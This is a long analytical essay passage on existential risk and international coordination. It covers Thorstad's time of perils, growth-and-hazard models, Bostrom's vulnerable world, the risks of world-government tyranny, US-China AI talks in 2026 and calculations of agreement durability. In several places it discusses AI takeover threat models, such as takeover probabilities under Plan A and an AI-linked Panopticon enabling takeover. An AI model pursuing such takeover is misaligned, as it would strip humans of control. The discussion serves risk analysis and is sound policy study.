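|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

He compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

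Thorstad doubts that better institutions could make the risk fall as far as the time of perils requires. The largest countries each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, and some others each contain around 5 per cent. A single decision-maker for the whole world would therefore consider the safety of at most about twenty times as many people as one of these countries' governments does, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. Governments could become more patient, for example by appointing commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. He also points out that if new technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future worse.

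### Replies to Thorstad

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, reply that unity would do more than make decision-makers care about more people. They use "world system of governance" to mean anything from a close union of sovereign states to a world state, provided that it settles disputes and greatly reduces war and rivalry between great powers. Under such a system, states would have less reason to rush to build dangerous weapons, and they could punish free riders. They could also redirect some of their military spending, which totaled $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023, to other dangers.

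This seems right as an answer to the factor of twenty. In the race models, two governments can each fear a disaster for their own people and still take reckless risks because of what the other might do. Ending the rivalry could lower the risk a great deal, even if neither government began to care about anyone else. But Jebari and Adler do not estimate how much. They claim only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, would be survivable.

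Jebari and Adler also have to show that such a system will arise and last. They draw on several theories of international relations that predict one, including Alexander Wendt's view that states and individuals will keep struggling for recognition as equals until a world state guarantees it. Wendt guesses that this will take about 200 years. If the risk of existential catastrophe is one in six per century, there is a 31 per cent chance that one happens first. As evidence of the trend, Jebari and Adler cite the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But trade between the European powers was also growing before they went to war in 1914. The political scientist John Mearsheimer objects that states will not peacefully submit to institutions that stronger states use for their own purposes, and Jebari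 and Adler largely leave this unanswered.

Readers of Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper complained that the paper sets advanced AI aside in a footnote, even though AI is the main reason many people expect a time of perils. These people think a superintelligence that shared human aims could manage every later danger. Another reader defended the omission because that claim is unproven and would need a long argument of its own.

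Thorstad's argument also does not weaken the ordinary case for coordination. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the United States should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes. Their calculation rests mostly on the lives of Americans alive today, so it would hold even if humanity had only a few centuries left.

### How growth might make the world safer

The economic case for a time of perils comes from a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which he later rebuilt with Philip Trammell. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly hazard as

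δ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. If x is 1, they sacrifice nothing for safety. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of their possible consumption, through bans on risky methods or spending on protection such as pandemic detection. The constant δ sets the overall level of risk, α measures how fast technology raises it, and β measures how much sacrifice lowers it.

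A planner chooses x each year to maximize people's expected well-being, giving less weight to later years. At first people are poor, so consumption matters a lot to them and they have less to lose. The planner therefore sacrifices no consumption, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, an extra dollar of consumption adds little, while the life it would put at risk has become more valuable. The planner then begins to give up consumption for safety, and under the right conditions the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in pollution.

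Long-run survival depends on two conditions. The first is that β is larger than α, which means a society could lower its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Otherwise, people could survive only by letting their consumption shrink towards zero.

The second concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Catastrophe is still eventually certain at that rate, as it would be if the risk were 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, then 1 in 8, and so on. The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely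 only when γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it is.

In their main example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and today's hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then slowly declines, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. They chose some of these values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent is an illustration, not a forecast.

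Thorstad considered the 2020 version the best argument for a time of perils but had several objections. One was that its hazard came from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from technology. Another was that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could direct one at Earth. The newer model avoids the first objection by making hazard depend directly on technology. It only partly addresses the second, because it assumes sacrifice always lowers risk.

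### If nobody decides for the whole world

Thorstad's remaining objection is that real governments will not choose the best policy. Carl Shulman, quoted by a commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, made a similar point about the original paper. The model treats policy as a single decision by the whole world about how much consumption to give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their policy results assume optimal policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn those results.

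Their equations allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Suppose that n identical countries each cause an equal share of the hazard. If one of them makes a sacrifice, the whole world becomes safer, but the country counts only its own people, who receive 1/n of the benefit. It therefore waits longer before giving anything up, and then gives up less. In the long run the hazard is higher than under a single planner by a factor of

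n^(β / (β + γ − 1))

With the values in the example, where β is 2, this is n^0.8. The table gives approximate results, with everything else as before.

| Independent countries | Years until they start to sacrifice | Highest yearly hazard | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single planner) | 25 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.28% | 49% |
| 10 | 105 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 20 | 130 | 1.5% | 2% |

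The favourable result depends heavily on there being a single decision-maker. Thorstad's factor of twenty makes the difference between a 2 per cent and a 65 per cent chance of survival here, because it applies to every year of a long dangerous period. Free riding makes survival less likely but does not rule it out, because the hazard still falls eventually, however many countries there are.

A permanent holdout would rule it out. If one country never gave up anything for safety, its contribution to the hazard would keep growing with technology, and no sacrifice by the others could offset that. But its government would have to keep ignoring a growing danger to its own people, which is less plausible over centuries than over a few election cycles.

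The calculation leaves out any advantage a country might gain over its rivals by taking risks, so it probably underestimates dangers that involve a race. It overestimates the danger if countries can make agreements, since an agreement brings their choices closer to those of the single planner for as long as it lasts.

Current spending suggests that governments are far from the planner's policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think the true sacrifice, including the cost of regulation, is much larger. At a seminar reported by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Ord suggested starting with 1 per cent of world output, which is thousands of times the 2020 figure.

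### How long agreements last

If an agreement has the same chance q of breaking down each year, the chance that it lasts T years is (1 − q)^T. The first row of the table uses q = 6.7 per cent, the yearly chance implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
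| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

An agreement with a 50 per cent chance of lasting a decade has only about a 3 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, the yearly chance of breakdown would have to be about 0.2 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for Plan A.

The yearly chance may change as an agreement gets older. Jebari and Adler cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued that international institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states prefer to keep using them. But New START expired without a replacement, and Poirier found that the effects of treaties tend to shrink with time.

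Nobody knows in advance how solid a new agreement is, and this also affects the long-term figures. Suppose half of all agreements are solid, with a 1 per cent chance of breakdown each year, and the other half nearly always fail within a decade. About half would still break down within ten years, as in the estimate for Plan A, but about 30 per cent, instead of 3 per cent, would last fifty years. An agreement that survived its first decade would probably be one of the solid ones.

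### Agreements that can end

Coordination against a recurring danger such as nuclear war has to last as long as the danger does, but one agreement can replace another. If 6.7 per cent of agreements collapse each year, they last about 15 years on average. If states took five years to replace each one, an agreement would be in force about three-quarters of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 0.02 per cent with an agreement and 0.2 per cent without. Over fifty years, the total risk is about 1 per cent with unbroken coordination, 3 per cent with the gaps and 9.5 per cent with no agreement. A series of short-lived treaties could therefore still remove most of the risk, provided that their collapse did not provoke a war.

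Gaps are much more dangerous when an agreement is meant to prevent a single irreversible step, such as building an unaligned superintelligence, because one gap may be enough for somebody to take it. But the agreement may need to last only until the step is safe. If researchers needed ten years to learn how to align a superintelligence, an agreement with a 6.7 per cent chance of breaking down each year would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting long enough. If they needed twenty years, the chance would be 25 per cent, and if they needed fifty, about 3 per cent. Faster safety research can therefore help as much as a more durable treaty.

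Some agreements have become largely unnecessary by succeeding. Once health workers had eradicated smallpox, countries no longer had to keep vaccinating, although they still had to guard the remaining laboratory stocks. Once companies had good substitutes, they had much less reason to go back to CFCs. An agreement on AI might end similarly if researchers found an alignment method cheap and reliable enough for every developer to want it. If the safe method remained slower or more expensive than the unsafe one, some developers would still be tempted to skip it, and somebody would have to keep stopping them. That might take either an agreement with no end date or a permanent world government, which could be dangerous in itself.

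A permanent freeze on technology would not remove the need for lasting coordination either. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk stays at today's level for ever if technology stagnates. If that risk were 0.1 per cent, humanity would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years. They use this to argue for faster growth, and write in the abstract of their December 2025 version that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. In their earlier version, they add that this is less clear when the danger comes from developing a technology, as with superintelligence, rather than from having it. A pause on that one technology could leave research on vaccines, verification and safer AI free to continue.

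## Could global coordination create existential risks of its own?

A world government that could force every unwilling state to comply could also stop every attempt to remove it. If it became a tyranny that nobody could end, that would itself be an existential catastrophe, which Ord calls a "world in chains". Tighter coordination may therefore reduce the risk from pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI while adding a risk of permanent tyranny. Total risk could be lowest with coordination much looser than a world government, unless some dangers cannot be controlled without one.

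### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom makes the best-known argument that such dangers may exist. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

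His main example is a world with "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make one by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed eventually, because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

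The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means a world like the present one, with three features:

- States cannot police their territory well enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
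- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths today, far short of extinction. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerns existential catastrophe, but mostly discusses the weaker one. Someone could accept the weaker version and still think existential risk is low.

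Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | A great many actors gain from small harms that add up to devastation | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
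| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

An easily made pathogen would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence under Type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless competitor.

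### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers giving up dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but thinks both offer only limited protection. Stopping all invention is hardly realistic, and a permanent stop would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This helps less if protective technologies are much harder to develop than destructive ones.

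Changing motives would do little against Type 1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to carry out such attacks, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could lie anywhere within several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers reduces that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers five powers of ten, halving would prevent devastation in about 6 per cent of cases, and if it covers three, in about 10 per cent.

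Much stronger policing is the remaining answer to Type 1. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they come in and alerts human officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can send police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Type 2a dangers call for a global authority that can hold states to an agreement even when they badly want to break it, because policing inside each country would not stop governments from attacking one another. Some Type 1 dangers would need both domestic policing and a global authority. If a single person could release a pathogen that killed billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. Bostrom concludes that combining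 the two could stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities. He adds in a note that either could in theory make matters worse, for instance if leaders with such powers took more foolish risks.

He also doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear. They might have only days or hours to respond, and a surveillance system takes years to build. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody could later switch on. As a safeguard, he suggests a system that works only when several independent parties agree and that shows officials only what they need to see.

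Bostrom claims less than this may suggest. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger policing and global governance. He counts this as one reason to want them, and its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He mostly sets aside the reasons against them and does not judge whether they outweigh this one. He presents the Panopticon as an illustration.

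### Caplan's estimates of lasting tyranny

The global authority in Bostrom's argument does not have to be democratic. He says one dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough for his hypothesis. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a single world authority could be more dangerous than the threats it was supposed to prevent.

Caplan, writing for the economics website Econlib in 2005, connected the two weaknesses that the Global Priorities Project saw in past totalitarian states, succession and competition from freer countries. In his view, a regime must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously far behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would escape this dilemma, and new technology could also help with succession. In a passage he quotes in another Econlib post, Caplan suggests that a regime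 could protect itself with genetic testing instead of searching for sceptical thoughts.

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (overall forecast) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
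| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they wish | 3% |
| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, and they cover a much longer period than most estimates in this field. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent a century, and a 25 per cent risk is about 2.8 per cent. The figures exclude tyrannies that last less than a thousand years, and one that lasted that long might still end.

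The 25 per cent covers any route to a single world government, including one where a totalitarian state conquers every other country and tyranny causes the unification, so it does not measure the danger of forming a world government by consent. For agreements that leave every country independent, such as the Montreal Protocol or Plan A, the closest figure is 0.1 per cent. Caplan's numbers therefore count against a world state but hardly against treaties.

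In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for world government, and that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". His argument depends on the other threats being small, and of all the dangers in the book that contained his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six could use Caplan's figures to reach the opposite conclusion. A world government that removed a quarter of that risk would lower it by about 4 percentage points a century, more than the 2.8 per cent chance of tyranny it would bring.

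### Tabarrok's objection to a global state

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that a state strong enough to prevent dangerous inventions everywhere would probably increase existential risk. Governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, often within their own borders. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world state would end wars between countries, but it could still massacre its citizens or fall into civil war.

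Tabarrok expects the task of controlling technology to make such a state worse. Its rulers would have to stay in power for centuries to do it, so they would have a reason to crush dissent and hold back any new industry whose owners might challenge them. They would also want dangerous technologies for themselves. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case somebody tried to break away. The Panopticon could also make an AI takeover easier, because it would connect an AI that watches everyone to an armed police force.

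He also questions whether a world government would use its power well. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels at home, though they could stop without any other country's cooperation. The subsidies persist because a small group gains a lot from them while everyone else loses too little to fight them. In a world state, the harm from a bad policy would be spread over even more people.

Tabarrok would rather rely on technological antidotes. Good vaccines and protective equipment could defend people from an engineered pathogen without surveillance, and faster research would make these defences available sooner. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until researchers find a defence. The total risk is about 18 per cent if that takes 20 years, but under 10 per cent if it takes 10.

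But faster research also brings dangerous inventions sooner, and the calculation assumes that a defence exists and that people survive long enough to find it. They may not have that time after somebody builds an unaligned superintelligence. Critics also complained that Tabarrok exaggerated what Bostrom recommends. Tabarrok's points about rulers' incentives still apply to any authority that could enforce a worldwide ban against a large state's will. They apply much less to specialized inspectors with no army, and he accepts that modest international oversight of the most dangerous technologies could help.

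### One policy for the whole world

Even a well-meaning world government could make a mistake that affected everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that it would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving to another country, and that voters would probably know even less about its policies than they do about their own country's.

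The value of different policies depends on the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each possible response to a new pathogen has a 30 per cent chance of failing badly. If the whole world adopts one response, it has a 30 per cent chance of failing everywhere. If ten countries choose independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in a million, and the countries that fail can copy one that succeeds. The difference matters a great deal if humanity needs only one surviving population.

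Now suppose the ten countries are choosing safety rules for laboratories, and one failure would release a pathogen nobody could stop. With the same 30 per cent chance of failure in each country, the chance of at least one release is about 97 per cent. It would be much safer for all ten to follow a single good set of rules. This suggests that countries could agree on common minimum rules for dangerous work while remaining free to try different vaccines, emergency plans and approaches to AI alignment.

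### Restraint without a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that states can be secure without a world ruler if they restrain one another, an arrangement he calls "negarchy". His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states shared a common government but kept their own militias, which made it hard for the central government or a neighbouring state to dominate them. For nuclear weapons, he favours arms control, in which states limit one another's forces without handing them to a world government.

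Mutual restraint among states keeps several centres of power, so a tyrant who captured one would still face the others. But independent members can also leave or cheat, and the American union broke down into civil war in 1861. Mutual restraint therefore seems better suited to a recurring danger such as nuclear war, where states may have time to repair an agreement, than to a technology that a few people could use to devastate civilization.

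### Who could read what people ask AI

Governments can also restrain one another while leaving their own citizens less protected. A critic of *AI 2040* argues that inspections under its Plan A would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost anything people do with AI, because taps on the optical cables in data centres would make the traffic available as plain text. *AI 2040* predicts that nearly all business, engineering and politics will involve AI by then, so whoever controlled the taps could watch most of society. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise download and run themselves.

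Plan A does set aside some computing power for services that keep no record of what users ask. According to the critic, it limits these services to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion would offer none. If the world used all three allowances in full, about a millionth of its computing power would be fully private. This fraction somewhat overstates the loss of privacy, because much of the rest would presumably be used for industrial work and research rather than personal questions. The critic's other complaint, that the plan has elaborate measures to stop the United States and China from leaving the deal but nothing similar to make them respect their citizens' privacy, is harder to dismiss.

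One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under Greenblatt's Plans B, C and D, in which one government or a few companies race ahead. Abuses of power would be easier because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would know less about how they trained and used it. In the author's view, only a complete shutdown of AI development could plausibly be less worrying. The author also said that Plan A would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models.

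Another participant answered that every plan for spreading power has a similar version that leaves the power with whoever carries it out. Washington and Beijing could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules, and both would gain by doing so. He thought only a very well-informed and determined public could prevent this, and was pessimistic about getting one.

The author's reply is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it doesn't show that the privacy rules would survive. Better equipment might help, because inspectors need to know that a data centre isn't training a forbidden system, and they may be able to check this without reading what its users write. A device that reported only the kind of calculation being run, and that several countries had to unlock together, would be close to the safeguard Bostrom suggests for surveillance in general.

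### When the added risk is too high

Suppose that existential risks other than tyranny come to 15 per cent this century, and that a powerful global regime would cut them to 3 per cent but add a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. These numbers are invented. If the two risks are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.05)

or about 7.9 per cent. The regime still removes nearly half of the original risk. It stops being worthwhile, judged only by existential risk, when the added chance of tyranny reaches about 12.4 per cent, because the total is then back at 15.

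A weaker regime might still do better. The next table adds two looser arrangements, again with invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Other risks | Added risk of permanent tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Agreement among the major powers | 8% | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| Verified near-universal regime | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| World government | 3% | 5% | 7.9% |

The world government is best at preventing catastrophes other than tyranny, but the near-universal regime has the lowest total risk. The world government's risk of tyranny would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent for the two totals to be equal.

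The result also depends on how dangerous the world already is. If the other risks were only 2 per cent and the world government cut them by the same factor of five, to 0.4 per cent, adding a 5 per cent chance of tyranny would raise the total to 5.4 per cent. Any added risk above about 1.6 per cent would make things worse. But a world without coordination could also end in tyranny, for example if one government won a race to superintelligence. If that chance were 2 per cent in the original example, the world government could add a risk of up to about 14 per cent before it did more harm than good.

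A permanent regime would also risk becoming a tyranny for as long as it lasted. If the chance of it becoming a permanent tyranny were 5 per cent a century, the chance of that happening within ten centuries would be about 40 per cent. Its founders could plan to dissolve it once better defences existed, but the people in charge by then would have to agree to give up power.

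## How likely is cooperation, and how much does that change the realistic level of risk?

Comparing treaties with a world government can show which would be safer, but not whether states would accept either. The United States and China opened a new dialogue on AI in 2026, but neither has agreed to limit how capable its systems may become.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The American government has been blunt about global regulation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. President Trump took the same line in November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He called the technology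 "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He presented it mainly as a way to spread AI to poorer countries and bring national rules closer together. China could join such a body without slowing its own companies, so the proposal is weak evidence that it would accept a cap on what they build.

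In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a yearly dialogue between governments on AI and a panel of 40 experts who report on AI's risks and benefits. The panel may not prescribe policies or deal with military uses, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders to a state or company. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's appointment.

The American position doesn't by itself rule out a deal like Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, with no global regulator. But the plan requires foreign inspectors and joint control of chips, which an administration that dislikes "globalist regulation" might find just as objectionable.

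### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, reports that the channel had no start date and that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

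Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

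That understanding has little substance. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, and neither side has published rules or a way to check that they are followed. The understanding is also not entirely new, since Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

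The White House had said the next round of the dialogue would be held by November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the date as 27 November and says officials were still settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Meanwhile the competition has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).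 If he means it, he sees winning SI much as American leaders saw their nuclear monopoly in 1946, and a government with that view has little reason to accept parity.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks.

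All of this is information sharing, the loosest form of coordination. It shows that both governments regard some AI accidents as a common problem, but not that either would slow down. A quarrel unrelated to AI could also end the dialogue, because China treats the dialogue as part of the trade talks and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, but Plan A would have to last until 2040.

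### Companies that ask for a slower pace

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from competing AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower frontier development in September 2026, and several of his American rivals supported him. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the proposal to deter reckless AI projects by sabotage, published an essay on the risk of losing control. According to VOA, he finds it "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

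Trump has refused to go that far. After the Shenzhen summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He would probably object on the same grounds to a rule strict enough to delay superintelligence by a decade.

The companies' statements still matter, since corporate lobbying is one of the domestic obstacles to an agreement. But an executive risks little by supporting a coordinated slowdown that the president has ruled out. A company's support would be better evidence if it continued when a specific bill threatened the company's revenue.

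### The Plan A authors' own odds

Plan A puts the chance that its deal, or something like it, happens at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. It is presented as a proposal rather than a prediction. People have some tendency to overrate the chances of their own plans, and even at 20 per cent the deal is four times as likely not to happen as to happen.

Timing is one difficulty. In the interview's scenario, a president chooses Plan A in 2028 or 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which implies a roughly even chance that it happens before Trump's successor takes office. A new president might be more willing to make a deal but have much less time to make one.

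The diplomacy of 2026 seems consistent with the 5 to 20 per cent range. The American and Chinese governments have opened a channel through which they could discuss limits on AI, but they have not begun to negotiate any. Each new American restriction on chips also gives China another reason to doubt that a deal would treat it as an equal.

### From the chance of a deal to the overall risk

A low risk under cooperation becomes a forecast only after allowing for the chance that states never agree and the chance that their agreement collapses. The calculation needs five quantities:

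- p is the chance that states make an agreement.
- d is the chance that it breaks down.
- H is the risk of catastrophe if it holds.
- B is the risk if it breaks down.
- N is the risk if there is never an agreement.

The overall risk is then

p × [(1 − d) × H + d × B] + (1 − p) × N

Ryan Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover under strong international cooperation at 7 per cent, which is used here for H. Plan A estimates a 50 per cent chance that its deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040, which is used for d. The risk is assumed to be 40 per cent both without an agreement and after one breaks down, which is close to what Greenblatt's other figures imply. His overall forecast for takeover is about 35 per cent, which presumably allows for some chance of an agreement. If that chance is 10 per cent and half of all agreements break down, the risk without a lasting agreement would have to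 be about 36.5 per cent to give his overall figure.

| Chance of an agreement (p) | Chance it breaks down (d) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7% |
| 100% | 50% | 23.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 36.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 38.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 39.2% |
| 0% | – | 40% |

On these assumptions, Plan A's range for p gives an overall risk of 37 to 39 per cent. That is more than five times the 7 per cent risk under a lasting agreement and only slightly below the risk with no agreement. The 7 per cent figure is therefore badly wrong as an estimate of the risk we are likely to face.

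Breakdown also matters a lot. Even if an agreement were certain, a 50 per cent chance of collapse would more than triple the risk, from 7 per cent to 23.5. When B equals N, the formula simplifies to

N − p × (1 − d) × (N − H)

so the reduction depends on the chance of getting an agreement that lasts, p × (1 − d). With p at 20 per cent, this is only 10 per cent. Multiplying it by the 33 points between 40 and 7 gives a reduction of 3.3 points.

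### If a failed agreement leaves things worse

If an agreement collapses, the world may be in a different position than it was before the agreement. The computing power built up in the meantime would make a new race faster, but what researchers had learned about alignment might make it safer.

The next table varies only the risk after a breakdown. Its last column gives the chance of breakdown above which the agreement would do more harm than good.

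| Risk after a breakdown (B) | Overall risk if an agreement is certain | If p = 20% | If p = 10% | Agreement does harm if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 35.2% | 37.6% | Never |
| 40% | 23.5% | 36.7% | 38.4% | Never |
| 50% | 28.5% | 37.7% | 38.9% | 77% |
| 60% | 33.5% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 62% |
| 80% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 45% |

The cut-off in the last column is (N − H) / (B − H). If the chance of breakdown is 50 per cent, an agreement is still worth making when B is 60 per cent, but not when B is 80 per cent. In the second case, making an agreement more likely raises the overall risk, so people who want to lower the risk should first make the agreement more durable or the aftermath of a breakdown less dangerous.

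### Figures that may already include breakdown

If an estimate of the risk "under Plan A" assumes only that governments sign the deal, it already includes the risk from breakdown. Multiplying by a separate chance of breakdown counts that risk twice and makes the agreement look less useful than the forecaster thinks it is.

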